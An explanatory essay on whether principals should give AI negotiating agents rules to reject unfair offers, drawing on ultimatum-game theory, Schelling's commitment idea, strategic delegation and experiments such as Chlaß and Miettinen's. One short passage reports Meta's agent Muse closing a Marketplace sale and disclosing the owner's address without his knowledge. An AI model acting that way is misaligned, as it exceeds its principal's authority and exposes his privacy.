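# Should people instruct their AI negotiators to reject unfair offers?

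## The question and the simple bargaining game behind it

An AI negotiator is a software agent, now usually a large language model with some tools, that bargains on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It can make offers, respond to them, and close a deal or walk away. Suppose a firm sends such an agent to buy a software licence that is worth 1,000 a year to the firm and costs the vendor 900 to supply. A sale would create a total gain of 100, which economists call the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides share it. After some haggling, the vendor makes a final offer of 990. At that price the vendor gets 90 of the surplus and the firm gets 10. If the agent walks away, both get nothing.

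The firm could have given its agent two instructions about refusing, and people easily confuse them. The first is never to pay more than 1,000, which is the firm's reservation value, the worst price that leaves it no worse off than having no deal. Refusing a price of 1,050 is therefore prudent. Refusing 990 is also prudent if another vendor sells the same licence for 960, because that offer lowers the reservation value to 960. Nobody disputes this instruction, although weaker agents sometimes fail at it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, the middle tier in 0.6 percent and the flagship models in none. For the weak models, Liang and Xu propose an automatic profit check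 before signing, which requires no view about fairness.

The other instruction is a refusal rule, which tells the agent to reject some offers that are better than no deal because they are unfair. The threshold is the smallest offer the rule lets the agent accept. If the firm sets the threshold at 30 of the 100, its agent must turn down any price above 970, including the vendor's 990, even though accepting 990 would have earned the firm 10. The question here is whether a principal should ever want such a rule, and it concerns only prices between 970 and 1,000. In practice the two instructions look alike, since both can reach the agent as a maximum price, and a vendor who hears "we can't go above 970" can't easily tell which kind of limit it is. The two instructions also require different information. The firm can work out its reservation value from its own books and alternatives, but to judge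 its share of the surplus it has to estimate the vendor's costs.

### The ultimatum game

Once the vendor has made its final offer, the situation is an ultimatum game, which economists have studied for decades. John Harsanyi described it in 1961. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. They play once, and both know the rules beforehand. In the licence example, the vendor is the proposer and the firm's agent is the responder.

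The standard way to solve the game is backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working back to the first. Suppose the sum is 100, divisible into whole units, and the offer is *x*. The responder decides last and gets *x* by accepting or 0 by refusing. A responder who cares only about money therefore accepts any offer of 1 or more and is indifferent at 0. The proposer can work this out too, and keeps 100 − *x* if the responder accepts, so the proposer offers the smallest *x* that the responder will accept. That is 1, or 0 if the proposer expects the responder to accept 0, which leaves the proposer with 99 or 100.

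This solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan must be the best available from every point the game could reach, including points the plans themselves prevent. A Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition that allows many more outcomes, because each plan only has to be a best reply to the other player's plan. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything under 40 and the proposer plans to offer exactly 40. The proposer keeps 60, and would get 0 by offering less and keep less than 60 by offering more. The responder gets 40, and no other plan would get more from a proposer who offers 40. Neither gains by changing plans, and the same reasoning supports a threshold of 20 or 70.

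Subgame perfection rules all of these out because it requires the responder's plan to be their best choice even if the proposer offers 10 anyway. Under the plan, the responder would reject the 10 and get nothing. A responder who wants money will accept instead, and a proposer who knows this will make the low offer. Game theorists call the plan a non-credible threat.

### What people offer and what they refuse

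People do not play this way. Since Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first experiment, proposers have usually offered 40 to 50 percent of the sum. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2004 and found that the typical offer was around 40 percent. Responders often refuse offers below 30 percent, and refusals are frequent at around 20 percent or less. The vendor's offer of 10 out of 100 is well inside the range many people would reject.

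How often people reject low offers depends on the stakes and the place. In some small-scale societies, people expect low offers and accept them. In Indonesia, players turned down 30 dollars out of 100, which was about two weeks' wages there. In a later experiment in India, with stakes as high as 40 weeks' wages, rejections almost disappeared. The Indian result needs some care, because the experimenters had told proposers that a responder trying to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer. A firm offered 10 million dollars out of 100 million probably should not assume that the laboratory figures apply to it.

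Researchers disagree about why people refuse unfair offers, but proposers do seem to take the risk of refusal into account. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick tested this in 1995 by varying whether a responder could punish the proposer. Only 30 percent of outcomes matched the prediction of backward induction when responders could punish, compared with nearly all when they could not. Much of what looks like generosity in the ordinary game therefore appears to be caution about a refusal.

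### Why a costly refusal could pay

This poses a puzzle for anyone who writes instructions for an agent. Once the offer of 10 has arrived, refusing it loses 10 that the responder can't recover in that deal. But if the proposer knows beforehand that the responder is ready to refuse anything under 40, the responder may well get 40.

Suppose the firm's agent deals with 100 vendors, each of whom would offer 10 to an agent that accepts anything. Without a refusal rule, the firm earns 1,000. With a threshold of 40, vendors who believe the rule offer 40, and the rest offer 10 and make no sale. The firm breaks even if 25 vendors believe the rule and earns more if more than 25 do. In general, if *x* is the offer an agent without the rule would receive and *t* is the threshold, the rule increases earnings when the share of counterparties who raise their offer to *t* exceeds *x*/*t*. A rule can therefore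 lose money in most deals and still be worth having, although this example leaves out several things, such as vendors who would rather lose the sale than offer 40.

The firm would do even better if it could announce the rule to gain the reputation, then avoid the losses by quietly accepting the 10 whenever a vendor offered it anyway. But vendors who found this out would go back to offering very little. To make sure it will actually refuse, the firm needs a way to take away its own option to accept.

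The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is not enough, because the seller knows the house is worth more than that to the buyer. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, and the seller can see that this is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets his price, and he gets it by making one of his own choices worse. Game theorists call this a commitment, a binding limit on one's own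 later choices that is meant to change what somebody else does.

Schelling also saw that a bargaining agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. A principal can give an agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and let the other side see both the instructions and their inflexibility. He imagined a board of directors that has authorised its buyer to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more" and that cannot meet again for several months. The buyer does not need to bluff, because he cannot agree to a higher price. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it in practice during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

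Schelling's buyer wants the lowest price he can get, fair or not, and the bet would support a greedy demand as well as a modest one. A refusal rule uses the same device only to secure a decent share. That difference may matter to the other party. Schelling acknowledged in passing that the tactic fails if the seller is so enraged that he keeps the house out of spite. Responders in the laboratory act the same way when they refuse 10 out of 100. Schelling also warned that if both parties bind themselves at the same time to incompatible positions, they will lose the sale.

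### Where AI agents already bargain

Firms and private sellers have begun to delegate bargaining to software. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and Boeing and BP also use automated procurement negotiation. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) adds Maersk and Vodafone to the list. In China, Alibaba's Accio supplies agents that negotiate prices with manufacturers, and a tool called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the second-hand market Xianyu. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees made 186 deals over real belongings without asking the employees to approve any of them.

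Other services let agents buy but not haggle. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, described an Amazon service that lets companies give an agent a budget and rules about which purchases need a person's approval. An executive at the compliance company Vanta told Shao that he expects small, frequent purchases to become fully autonomous, while deals of seven figures and up will always involve a human. A refusal rule would fit naturally among these rules, and it would mostly govern the small, frequent deals that nobody reviews individually.

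Sometimes the principal doesn't see an offer before the agent accepts it. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported on a man who let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out the man's address and arranged a pickup, all before he realised that anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions, and Meta was investigating. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, treated the case as a matter of privacy, but it also bears on price. An owner who learns of a sale only afterwards cannot turn down a poor offer, so he has to include any limits in the agent's instructions from the start.

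### What the rule needs in order to work

A rule to refuse unfair offers earns money only if four conditions hold; otherwise it just loses deals. The first is that the other side can see the rule. Schelling called commitment a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it, but an AI agent's instructions are normally in a prompt that only the person it negotiates for can read.

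The counterparty also has to believe the rule. Schelling's directors could not meet for months, but a manager can usually rewrite a prompt in a minute, and a vendor who suspects this may call the manager. Schelling noticed the same weakness in the bet on the house, since the seller could pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Software might eventually make binding commitments easier. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, listed the ability to make credible commitments among the things advanced AI may change, and worried that both sides would then rush to commit first.

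Third, the principal has to set the threshold well, which is hard when nobody knows the exact surplus. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, modelled a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that follow the same fairness rule but estimate the product's value differently. Each agent applies the rule to its own estimate, so there may be no price that both accept, even when a sale would benefit both principals.

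Finally, the agent has to refuse the low offer when it comes. Evidence from agents without a rule to do so is mixed. In Liang and Xu's experiments, 98.9 percent of negotiations ended in agreement, so those models rarely walked away. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then met in more than 180,000 negotiations. One entrant told its agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents walked away from it so routinely that it struggled to win much value. However, MIT Sloan attributes these departures to the agent's tactics, and a model that walks away from a ruthless negotiator may still accept a polite offer of 10 out of 100.

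## How an agent bound to refuse low offers changes what is offered

If a refusal rule helps, it does so before the agent has refused anything, because the vendor expects the agent to refuse a low offer and so offers more. Economists first studied this effect closely in firms that compete for customers and whose owners leave the decisions to managers.

Schelling had pointed out that an agent can make a threat believable even without fixed orders, by having different interests from the principal. A private driver who threatens to sue after a collision may be bluffing, but the other side takes an insurance company's threat more seriously because the company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases. John Vickers (1985), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, built this idea into models of competing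 firms. Economists call it strategic delegation, which means handing a decision to an agent with different aims or orders because this changes what a rival does.

### A manager who sells too much

Suppose two firms make the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The price adjusts until everything sells, and the price minus the cost of making one unit is 12 minus the firms' total output. If firm 1 produces *q*₁ and firm 2 produces *q*₂, firm 1 earns *q*₁ × (12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂).

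A profit-maximizing manager at Firm 1 who expects Firm 2 to produce *q*₂ will choose *q*₁ = (12 − *q*₂)/2. Firm 2's manager reasons the same way, and their outputs are best replies to each other only when both firms produce 4. Profit per unit is then 12 − 8 = 4, so each firm earns 16.

Now suppose that only firm 1's owner adds a bonus of 3 per unit sold to the manager's contract. (The owner can lower the manager's basic salary to offset this, so the models leave out the cost of the bonus.) The manager now behaves as if each unit earned 3 more than it does, and produces (15 − *q*₂)/2. Firm 2's manager has seen the contract, expects firm 1 to produce a lot, and cuts back. Each manager's output is now the best response to the other's when firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 produces 3. Each unit earns 3, so firm 1 makes a profit of 18 and firm 2 makes 9.

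Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 produces less. Once firm 2 has settled on 3, firm 1's owner would prefer that the manager produce 4.5 instead of 6, which would earn 20.25. But if the owner could step in and cut production, firm 2 would expect that and would not go down to 3. The firm that wants to announce a refusal rule and then quietly accept the 10 has the same problem. In both cases the principal profits from an agent who will do something the principal would later prefer to stop.

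Firm 2's owner can hire the same kind of manager. If each owner chooses the best bonus given what the other is paying, both pay 2.4 per unit. Each firm then produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, compared with 16 when neither paid a bonus. Neither owner gains by dropping the bonus alone, because that owner would earn only 10.24. Customers benefit from the lower price.

### When it pays to look gentle

Sklivas found that delegating decisions to managers moves a market towards perfect competition when firms set quantities, but towards collusion when they set prices. If one firm produces more, its rival's best reply is to produce less, so an owner gains by having an aggressive manager. If one firm raises its price, its rival's best reply is to raise its price too, so an owner gains by having a manager who is reluctant to undercut.

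For example, suppose that production costs nothing and that each firm sells 12 units, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. Without delegation, both firms charge 12, sell 12 units and earn 144. If one owner fines the manager 9 for every unit sold, that manager will charge 18, and the rival will respond by charging 15. Both firms gain, with the first now earning 162 and the rival 225. If each owner chooses the best fine given the other's, both fines will be 12, and both firms will charge 24 and earn 288. These gains are unusually large because customers here never buy less in total when both prices rise, but the firms would move in the same direction in a more realistic market.

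Bargaining over a fixed surplus is closer to competition in quantities. As long as there is a deal, whatever a tougher agent gains comes from the counterparty. Like firm 1 with its sales bonus, a principal who gives an agent a refusal rule needs the other side to back down.

### Owners who avoided the aggressive contract

People do not always back down. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the quantity model with 72 students in Berlin. They used the market described above but replaced 12 with 60, which makes every profit 25 times as large.

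Each firm had an owner and a manager, who stayed together for 15 rounds called years. At the start of each year, each owner chose between an ordinary contract, which paid the manager according to profit, and an aggressive contract, which added a sales bonus. Everyone in the market saw both owners' choices, and the managers then chose an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28. In one version, the same two firms competed throughout. In another, firms met a new rival each year and managers chose output four times a year. In the third, firms also met a new rival each year, but managers chose output only once a year.

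According to the theory, an owner should choose the aggressive contract whatever the other owner does, but owners chose it in only 17.8, 16.1 and 26.7 percent of cases in the three versions. When firms met new rivals and managers chose four times a year, no owner used it in the last five years.

The owners turned out to be right, because of how the managers behaved. A manager with an ordinary contract who faced an aggressive rival should have cut output from 20 to 16. Instead, such managers produced between 20.6 and 23.0 on average. The aggressive managers were also less aggressive than the theory predicts, producing between 23.9 and 26.3 instead of 28. An earlier version of the paper, Huck, Müller and Normann's *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), lists what owners actually earned with each combination of contracts:

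| Own contract and rival's contract | Theory | Same rival throughout | New rival each year, four choices | New rival each year, one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary against ordinary | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Aggressive against ordinary | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
| Ordinary against aggressive | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
| Aggressive against aggressive | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |

In theory, if only one owner switched to the aggressive contract, that owner's earnings would rise from 400 to 450. In the version with a fixed rival, they fell from 416 to 293. They fell much less when managers met only once, from 358 to 343, perhaps because the managers had less reason to punish each other. But the ordinary contract still earned more in every version, whichever contract the rival had.

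The managers gave up little by resisting. Against an aggressive rival producing 24, a manager with an ordinary contract earned 42 points by producing 20 and 37 by producing 24. Giving up those 5 points cut the aggressive manager's pay from 53 to 40 and the profit of that manager's owner from 380 to 290. Huck and colleagues think the managers disliked earning less than their rivals and were willing to give up some earnings to prevent it. They also suspect the theory might predict behavior better when the two firms have different costs, since some inequality is then unavoidable.

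This is a warning for anyone who wants to use a refusal rule to take most of the surplus. A vendor who feels squeezed by an offer of 5 out of 100 can also retaliate by walking away, and loses only 5 by doing so. Delegation seems to have worked better in an ultimatum game that Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy studied in 2001. According to Huck and colleagues, proposers there earned significantly more when they sent a delegate, and responders may have been less willing to punish a proposer when a refusal would also hurt the delegate. An AI agent has no wages to lose, so a principal who sends one probably can't count on that sympathy.

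### Making the responder the first mover

In the licence example from the previous section, the vendor makes the final offer and the surplus to divide is 100. Suppose the firm gives its agent a threshold of *t*, which the vendor can see and nobody can change until the negotiation is over. Backward induction now starts with an agent that has no choice to make, because it will accept *t* or more and refuse anything less. The vendor keeps 100 − *t* if it offers exactly *t*, less if it offers more, and nothing if it offers less. The vendor therefore offers *t*, as long as *t* is less than 100.

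A firm that cares only about money can work this out before it writes the instruction, so it sets the threshold at 99. The vendor, whose costs are 900, then sells the licence for 901. Without the rule, the same reasoning gives a price of 999. The vendor makes the last offer in both cases, but a threshold the vendor can see is a take-it-or-leave-it demand that the firm has made first.

Subgame perfection ruled out the responder's plan to refuse any offer under 40, but that plan also becomes credible once an agent that cannot accept less carries it out.

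The vendor's alternatives limit how much the firm can demand. If the vendor could earn 20 by serving another customer, it would reject any deal that left it with less, so the highest threshold that works would be 80. The argument also assumes that the vendor can see the instruction and has not already committed to an incompatible demand.

A threshold of 99 leaves the vendor in the same position as a responder who receives an offer of 1. Many people refuse offers that low, so vendors probably won't always accept a threshold that high.

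### A visible threshold in the laboratory

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested the theory with 288 students in Jena, Germany. They kept the same role throughout and never met the same partner twice. In each of 16 rounds, a proposer and a responder had 12 euros to divide in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Agreement was therefore worth 10 euros more than disagreement, and in theory a responder who could commit should have demanded all 10.

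Each student played one of three versions of the game. In the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder set a threshold and the proposer made an offer without seeing it. In the second, the proposer saw the threshold before making the offer. The responder could still raise the threshold at that point but not lower it, because the software would not carry out a deal below it.

In the third version, the proposer could also make a commitment. Both players chose at the same time, the proposer naming the least they would keep and the responder naming the least they would accept. If these demands added up to more than 12 euros, the pair could not reach a deal. Proposers gain nothing by committing, because a proposer who stays flexible can see the responder's threshold, offer exactly that amount and keep the rest. A proposer who commits gets the same or less, or causes a breakdown. The theory therefore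 predicts that proposers will not commit, and that responders will again get 10 of the 12 euros.

The results were quite different. These are Chlaß and Miettinen's estimates for the last round, when the students had had time to learn:

| Version of the game | Responder's threshold | Responder's payoff | Proposer's payoff | Agreement rate compared with hidden threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden threshold | 3.96 | 3.63 | 5.91 | – |
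| Visible threshold | 6.70 | 5.94 | 5.73 | 21 points higher |
| Both players can commit | 6.36 | 6.05 | 6.12 | 26 points higher |

The estimated average threshold over all rounds was about 6.4 euros in the two versions with commitment. This is probably about half a euro higher than the average the students entered, because the statistical method treats a threshold of 6 as lying anywhere between 6 and 6.99. The most common choice was exactly 6, and nobody demanded 10. But in the ordinary game, seven proposers tried to keep 10 euros or more, 39 times in total.

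Responders earned about 2.3 euros more when the proposer could see their threshold, an increase of more than 60 percent. Surprisingly, the proposers' payoff fell by only about 0.2 euros, which was not statistically significant. The paper's conclusion describes responders as earning more than proposers in this version, but they were only an estimated 0.2 euros ahead in the last round, and the difference over all 16 rounds was not significant.

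The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed. A failed deal costs the pair 10 euros, because they get 2 euros between them instead of 12. If 21 more pairs in every 100 reach a deal, the average pair gains 2.1 euros, which is almost exactly the responder's gain minus the proposer's loss. Proposers gave away more in each deal, offering about 40 percent of the money in the ordinary game and roughly half when they could see the threshold, but far fewer of their deals failed.

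One possible explanation is that the proposers had better information. In the ordinary game they had to guess the threshold, and some guessed too low. When they could see the threshold, they knew exactly what they needed to offer. Chlaß and Miettinen never showed proposers a threshold that the responder could still lower, so their experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the threshold from the effect of knowing it was final. However, they cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders announced both a threshold and the price they would pay for backing down. Proposers conceded more when that price was high enough to make the threshold credible, so being bound seems to matter as well.

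When both players could commit, most proposers did, even though they had nothing to gain. By the end, almost everyone in both roles was demanding 5 or 6 euros, and clashes had nearly disappeared because both sides had the same obvious number in mind. Getting there took time, and over all 16 rounds responders earned about 0.3 euros less than when only they could commit.

### Learning to use a commitment

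The benefits of a visible threshold grew with experience. Chlaß and Miettinen's estimates imply that it was worth about 0.7 euros to the responder in the first round and 2.3 euros in the last. In the ordinary game, responders slowly lowered their hidden thresholds, by about 0.04 euros a round. This is to be expected, since a hidden threshold loses the responder a deal whenever an offer falls below it and cannot lead that proposer to offer more.

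*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) also found that people need time to see the benefit of limiting their own options. In the experiment, 254 participants in Copenhagen played a game in which two players each demanded part of 100 points. If the demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing. The first player's demand normally limits what the second can get. If the first demands 80, the second must settle for 20 or get nothing.

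In one version, the second player could choose not to see the first player's demand, and the first player knew whether they had. If the second player chose not to look, asking for 80 was risky, because the second player couldn't adjust to a number they hadn't seen. Each player's safest guess was that the other would ask for half. Choosing not to look should therefore raise the second player's share from almost nothing to 50, at least if everyone cares only about money.

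The second players learned to look away, but only after many of the 15 rounds. When the first player could not observe the decision, looking away gave no advantage, and second players learned much faster that they should look. Poulsen thinks people start with the belief that information is always good, as it usually is. Someone who writes instructions for a bargaining agent may similarly assume that the agent should always be free to take the best available deal.

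### Why responders stopped at half

The responders in Jena could have demanded more than 6 euros, and the theory predicted that they would. A liking for equal splits can't fully explain why they didn't, because about 80 percent of experienced proposers in the ordinary game tried to keep more than half. Another theory is that people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This can explain why responders avoided risky thresholds, but not why proposers committed to an equal split when they would have done at least as well by waiting.

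Chlaß and Miettinen prefer an explanation based on reciprocity, which James Cox and colleagues had modeled mathematically. In the model, people look at the best outcome the other player has left open to them. If that outcome is worse than an equal split, they become spiteful and value each euro the other player gets at −*θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the responder commits to a threshold *t* above 6. The proposer can then get at most 12 − *t*, which is less than half, so it turns spiteful. Agreeing is worth 12 − *t* − *θt* to the proposer and a breakdown is worth 2, so the proposer agrees only if *t* is at most 10/(1 + *θ*). If *θ* is 0, the proposer doesn't care about the responder's payoff and accepts any threshold up to 10. If *θ* is 2/3, the limit is exactly 6, and a responder who commits to 7 gets nothing.

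The same value of *θ* also fits the ordinary game. For a responder who receives a low offer *x*, accepting is worth *x* − *θ*(12 − *x*), and a breakdown that leaves the proposer with 2 euros is worth −2*θ*. The responder therefore accepts if *x* is at least 10*θ*/(1 + *θ*). With *θ* at 2/3, this is 4 euros, very close to the estimated threshold. The same assumption about spite can therefore explain both the hidden thresholds of about 4 and the visible ones of about 6.

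The 2 euros that the proposer gets after a breakdown lower both figures. If both players got nothing after a breakdown, the hidden threshold in this model would be 12*θ*/(1 + *θ*), or 4.8 euros, rather than 4, and the limit on a visible threshold would be 12/(1 + *θ*), or 7.2 euros, rather than 6. A proposer with something to fall back on loses less by refusing a demand, and so refuses smaller ones. A vendor with other customers waiting may do the same.

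The model probably overestimates how spiteful the proposers were. Around a fifth of the responders' visible thresholds were 7 euros or more, and all of those negotiations would have failed if every proposer had a *θ* of 2/3. But the last-round payoffs add up to 11.67 of the 12 euros, which implies that only about 3 percent of deals failed. Chlaß and Miettinen also say that proposers partly learned to give in.

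They also consider whether people care how many real choices each side has. In the ordinary game, a proposer can choose among about a dozen offers with different consequences, while the responder can only accept or refuse. Each euro added to a visible threshold removes one of the proposer's options, and a threshold of 10 leaves only two. A moderate threshold removes the proposer's most selfish options and leaves most of the others.

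To test this, Chlaß and Miettinen gave the students a questionnaire about moral reasoning after the game. Proposers who put more weight on equal rights tended to keep less for themselves when the responder had a visible threshold. The effect weakened as the threshold rose, and their estimates imply that it disappears at about 6 euros. This pattern fits the idea that proposers are willing to compensate a responder who has less power, but not one who uses a commitment to take more than half. It is only a correlation, though, and the analysis included many other measures of moral reasoning and personality.

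### What this suggests about a moderate rule

A principal who can show the other side a binding threshold has to decide how high to set it. If proposers always accept a threshold of 6 euros, a threshold of 7 earns more on average only if at least 86 percent of them accept it. For a threshold of 8, more than 75 percent must accept, and for all 10, more than 60 percent. These rates are lower than one might expect, so a high threshold isn't obviously a mistake.

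In Jena, a threshold of 7 may have been about as profitable as a threshold of 6. Even if all the failed deals in the last round involved thresholds of 7 or more, about five in six of those demands must have succeeded, by a rough calculation from estimated averages. No one tried a threshold of 10, so its result is unknown, though a vendor's program that only maximises profit might accept even that. But the responders who asked for about half had already captured most of the available benefit, without relying on the proposer to tolerate a larger demand.

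This experiment was simpler than most commercial bargaining. The students knew exactly how much money there was, risked only a few euros, and could trust the software to enforce every threshold. They could also see what an equal split was, although there were two ways to define it. Splitting the 12 euros on the table equally gives each player 6. But the proposer would have had 2 euros without a deal, so splitting the surplus equally gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5. A responder who insisted on 6 was therefore asking for 60 percent of the surplus, and most proposers seem to have considered that fair. A firm that tells its agent to insist on half should specify half of what, and choose a definition that the vendor is likely to accept as fair too.

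## What happens when the other side cannot see or believe the instruction

In the Jena experiment, software showed the responder's threshold to the proposer and then enforced it. But when a firm types a refusal rule into its AI agent's prompt, the vendor can't read the prompt, and the firm can change it at any time.

### Why a hidden rule may have no effect

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that under certain conditions, a contract between a principal and an agent can't serve as a commitment if the other side can't see it.

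Suppose that in the ultimatum game, the firm secretly tells its agent to reject any offer below 40 out of 100. The vendor can't see this rule, so it makes the same offer it would have made without it. If it offers 10, the agent refuses and the firm loses 10. If it offers 40, the agent accepts, as it would have without the rule. A hidden rule therefore never earns the firm more than no rule, and sometimes earns it less. A vendor who knows that the firm only cares about money can work this out, conclude that the agent will accept almost anything, and make a low offer.

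In Jena, when the threshold was hidden, responders slowly lowered their thresholds and proposers tried to keep more and more for themselves. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that these proposers' demands grew about three times as fast as the thresholds of responders in the visible version.

Katz's negative result depends on what both sides know about the agent. They must know that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting the agent to work hard, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions typically fail in practice. When they fail, contract terms that the principal chose only to motivate the agent or to share risk may also work as a commitment. For example, a firm might pay its human buyer a bonus only for deals that capture at least 30 of the surplus, because otherwise the buyer would accept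 the first offer without bargaining. A vendor who knows that firms often pay buyers this way can expect this one to refuse an offer of 10, even without seeing the contract.

An AI agent doesn't need a bonus, so the vendor can't make the same inference. But firms also limit what their software can do for reasons unrelated to bargaining. Some of the weaker models in Liang and Xu's experiments signed contracts that lost money, and a firm that worries about this might set a maximum price of 970 instead of 1,000 to leave room for mistakes. If vendors know that firms commonly do this, they may believe the lower limit exists without seeing it.

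### When a hidden instruction can still matter

Hidden instructions can support more than one outcome in the ultimatum game. If vendors expect AI buyers to refuse anything under 40, and so offer exactly 40, a firm loses nothing by giving its agent that threshold. This is the Nash equilibrium from the first section, except that an agent that follows its instructions would actually refuse an offer of 10. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the theory to games in which players take turns and both can sign hidden contracts, and finds that such contracts can sustain many outcomes.

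But this outcome is fragile. If even one vendor in a hundred offers 10 by mistake, the firm earns slightly more by dropping the rule, and nobody will notice the change.

Fershtman and Kalai (*Unobserved Delegation*, 1997) described situations in which hidden delegation helps a player who could have played in person. They found that the potential benefit depends on whether the agent receives incentives or instructions, whether the game is repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. A refusal rule in a prompt is an instruction rather than an incentive. The next section covers how a firm can build a reputation in repeated dealings.

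An example much simpler than their model shows why the chance of being observed matters. Suppose a vendor has a probability *p* of discovering the agent's real instructions. Vendors offer 40 if they discover a threshold of 40, and 10 if they discover that there is no rule. In the worst case for the firm, vendors who discover nothing also offer 10. An agent with the rule refuses every offer of 10, so it earns 40*p* on average, while an agent without the rule earns 10. The rule earns more if *p* is above 25 percent.

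But vendors who discover nothing can do the same calculation. If they know that *p* is 30 percent, they can conclude that the firm has good reason to use the rule, and should offer 40 as well. The rule could then work on every vendor, even though most never see it. If vendors would offer only 1 to an agent without a rule, as the standard theory predicts, *p* would only need to exceed 2.5 percent. This assumes that the firm chooses only between no rule and a threshold of 40, and that vendors reason carefully about what the firm would do.

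Unreliable evidence may be less useful than a small chance of reliable evidence. Huck and colleagues cite Bagwell's 1995 proof that, when players don't randomize, any noise in what the second player observes removes the first player's advantage. A second player who is already sure what the first player did will treat any surprising signal as an error, so the first player gains nothing by doing something different. Similarly, a vendor who is convinced that firms never use refusal rules may assume that a screenshot of one is fake.

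### Hidden delegates in the laboratory

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested hidden delegation in an ultimatum game. A delegate could make or answer the offer for a principal, who set the delegate's pay for each possible division of the money.

According to Chlaß and Miettinen, sending a delegate helped either side when the other side could see the delegate's incentives. But when proposers couldn't see the incentives of a responder's delegate, the responder got a smaller share than without one. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute this to proposers thinking the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. This is worse than Katz's argument implies, which is that a hidden contract should at least not hurt the responder.

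Proposers gained from using a delegate whether it was required or optional. They weren't using the delegate as a commitment, so Fershtman and Gneezy conclude that delegation must also work in some other way. Huck and colleagues, who discussed an earlier version of the study, suggest that adding a third player makes the game feel more competitive, which may bring people's behavior closer to the standard prediction.

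A vendor may well think that software is even less likely than a human delegate to turn down money out of anger, and there is some evidence for this, since the models in Liang and Xu's experiments rarely walked away. A firm that replaces its human buyer with an AI agent and tells vendors nothing about the agent's instructions might therefore receive lower offers than before. The rule would have to make up for this loss before the firm gained from it.

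Delegates do not always have the same effect, though. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), principals hired agents to make proposals for them. When principals had to use agents, proposals were significantly higher than when principals made their own, contrary to several earlier studies. Choy and colleagues think the responder's power to reject and the structure of the agent's contract can both affect the result.

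Limits that the other side can't see may also prevent deals. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) describes an experiment by Schotter and colleagues in which the two sides had different information about values and costs. About 6 percent of negotiations failed when the principals met face to face, compared with roughly 15 percent when one of them gave an agent a limit and had only one chance to instruct it. The higher failure rate was mainly due to the limit, and it changed little whether the agent earned a fixed fee or a commission.

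The 2022 study also reported its own experiment, with 40 people in each of eight conditions. The agent worked for the proposer, who in some conditions set the highest or lowest offer the agent could make. Responders knew what kind of limit the agent had, but not the number. The smallest offers they would accept did not differ significantly between conditions. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign that people concede more when they know only that an agent has some limit.

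### How many counterparties have to believe the rule

As explained in the first section, a refusal rule benefits the firm only if the share of vendors who believe it exceeds the low offer divided by the threshold. If vendors would offer 20 to an agent without a rule and the firm sets a threshold of 50, the break-even share is 40 percent. The table gives the share for other values.

| Offer without the rule | Threshold of 30 | Threshold of 40 | Threshold of 50 |
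|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| 20 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 30 | – | 75% | 60% |

The table's figures hold only if every believer gives in, which becomes less likely as the threshold rises. They may therefore overstate the advantage of high thresholds, which comes from each believer paying more. If a fifth of believers walked away from a threshold of 50, the break-even share would rise from 40 to 50 percent.

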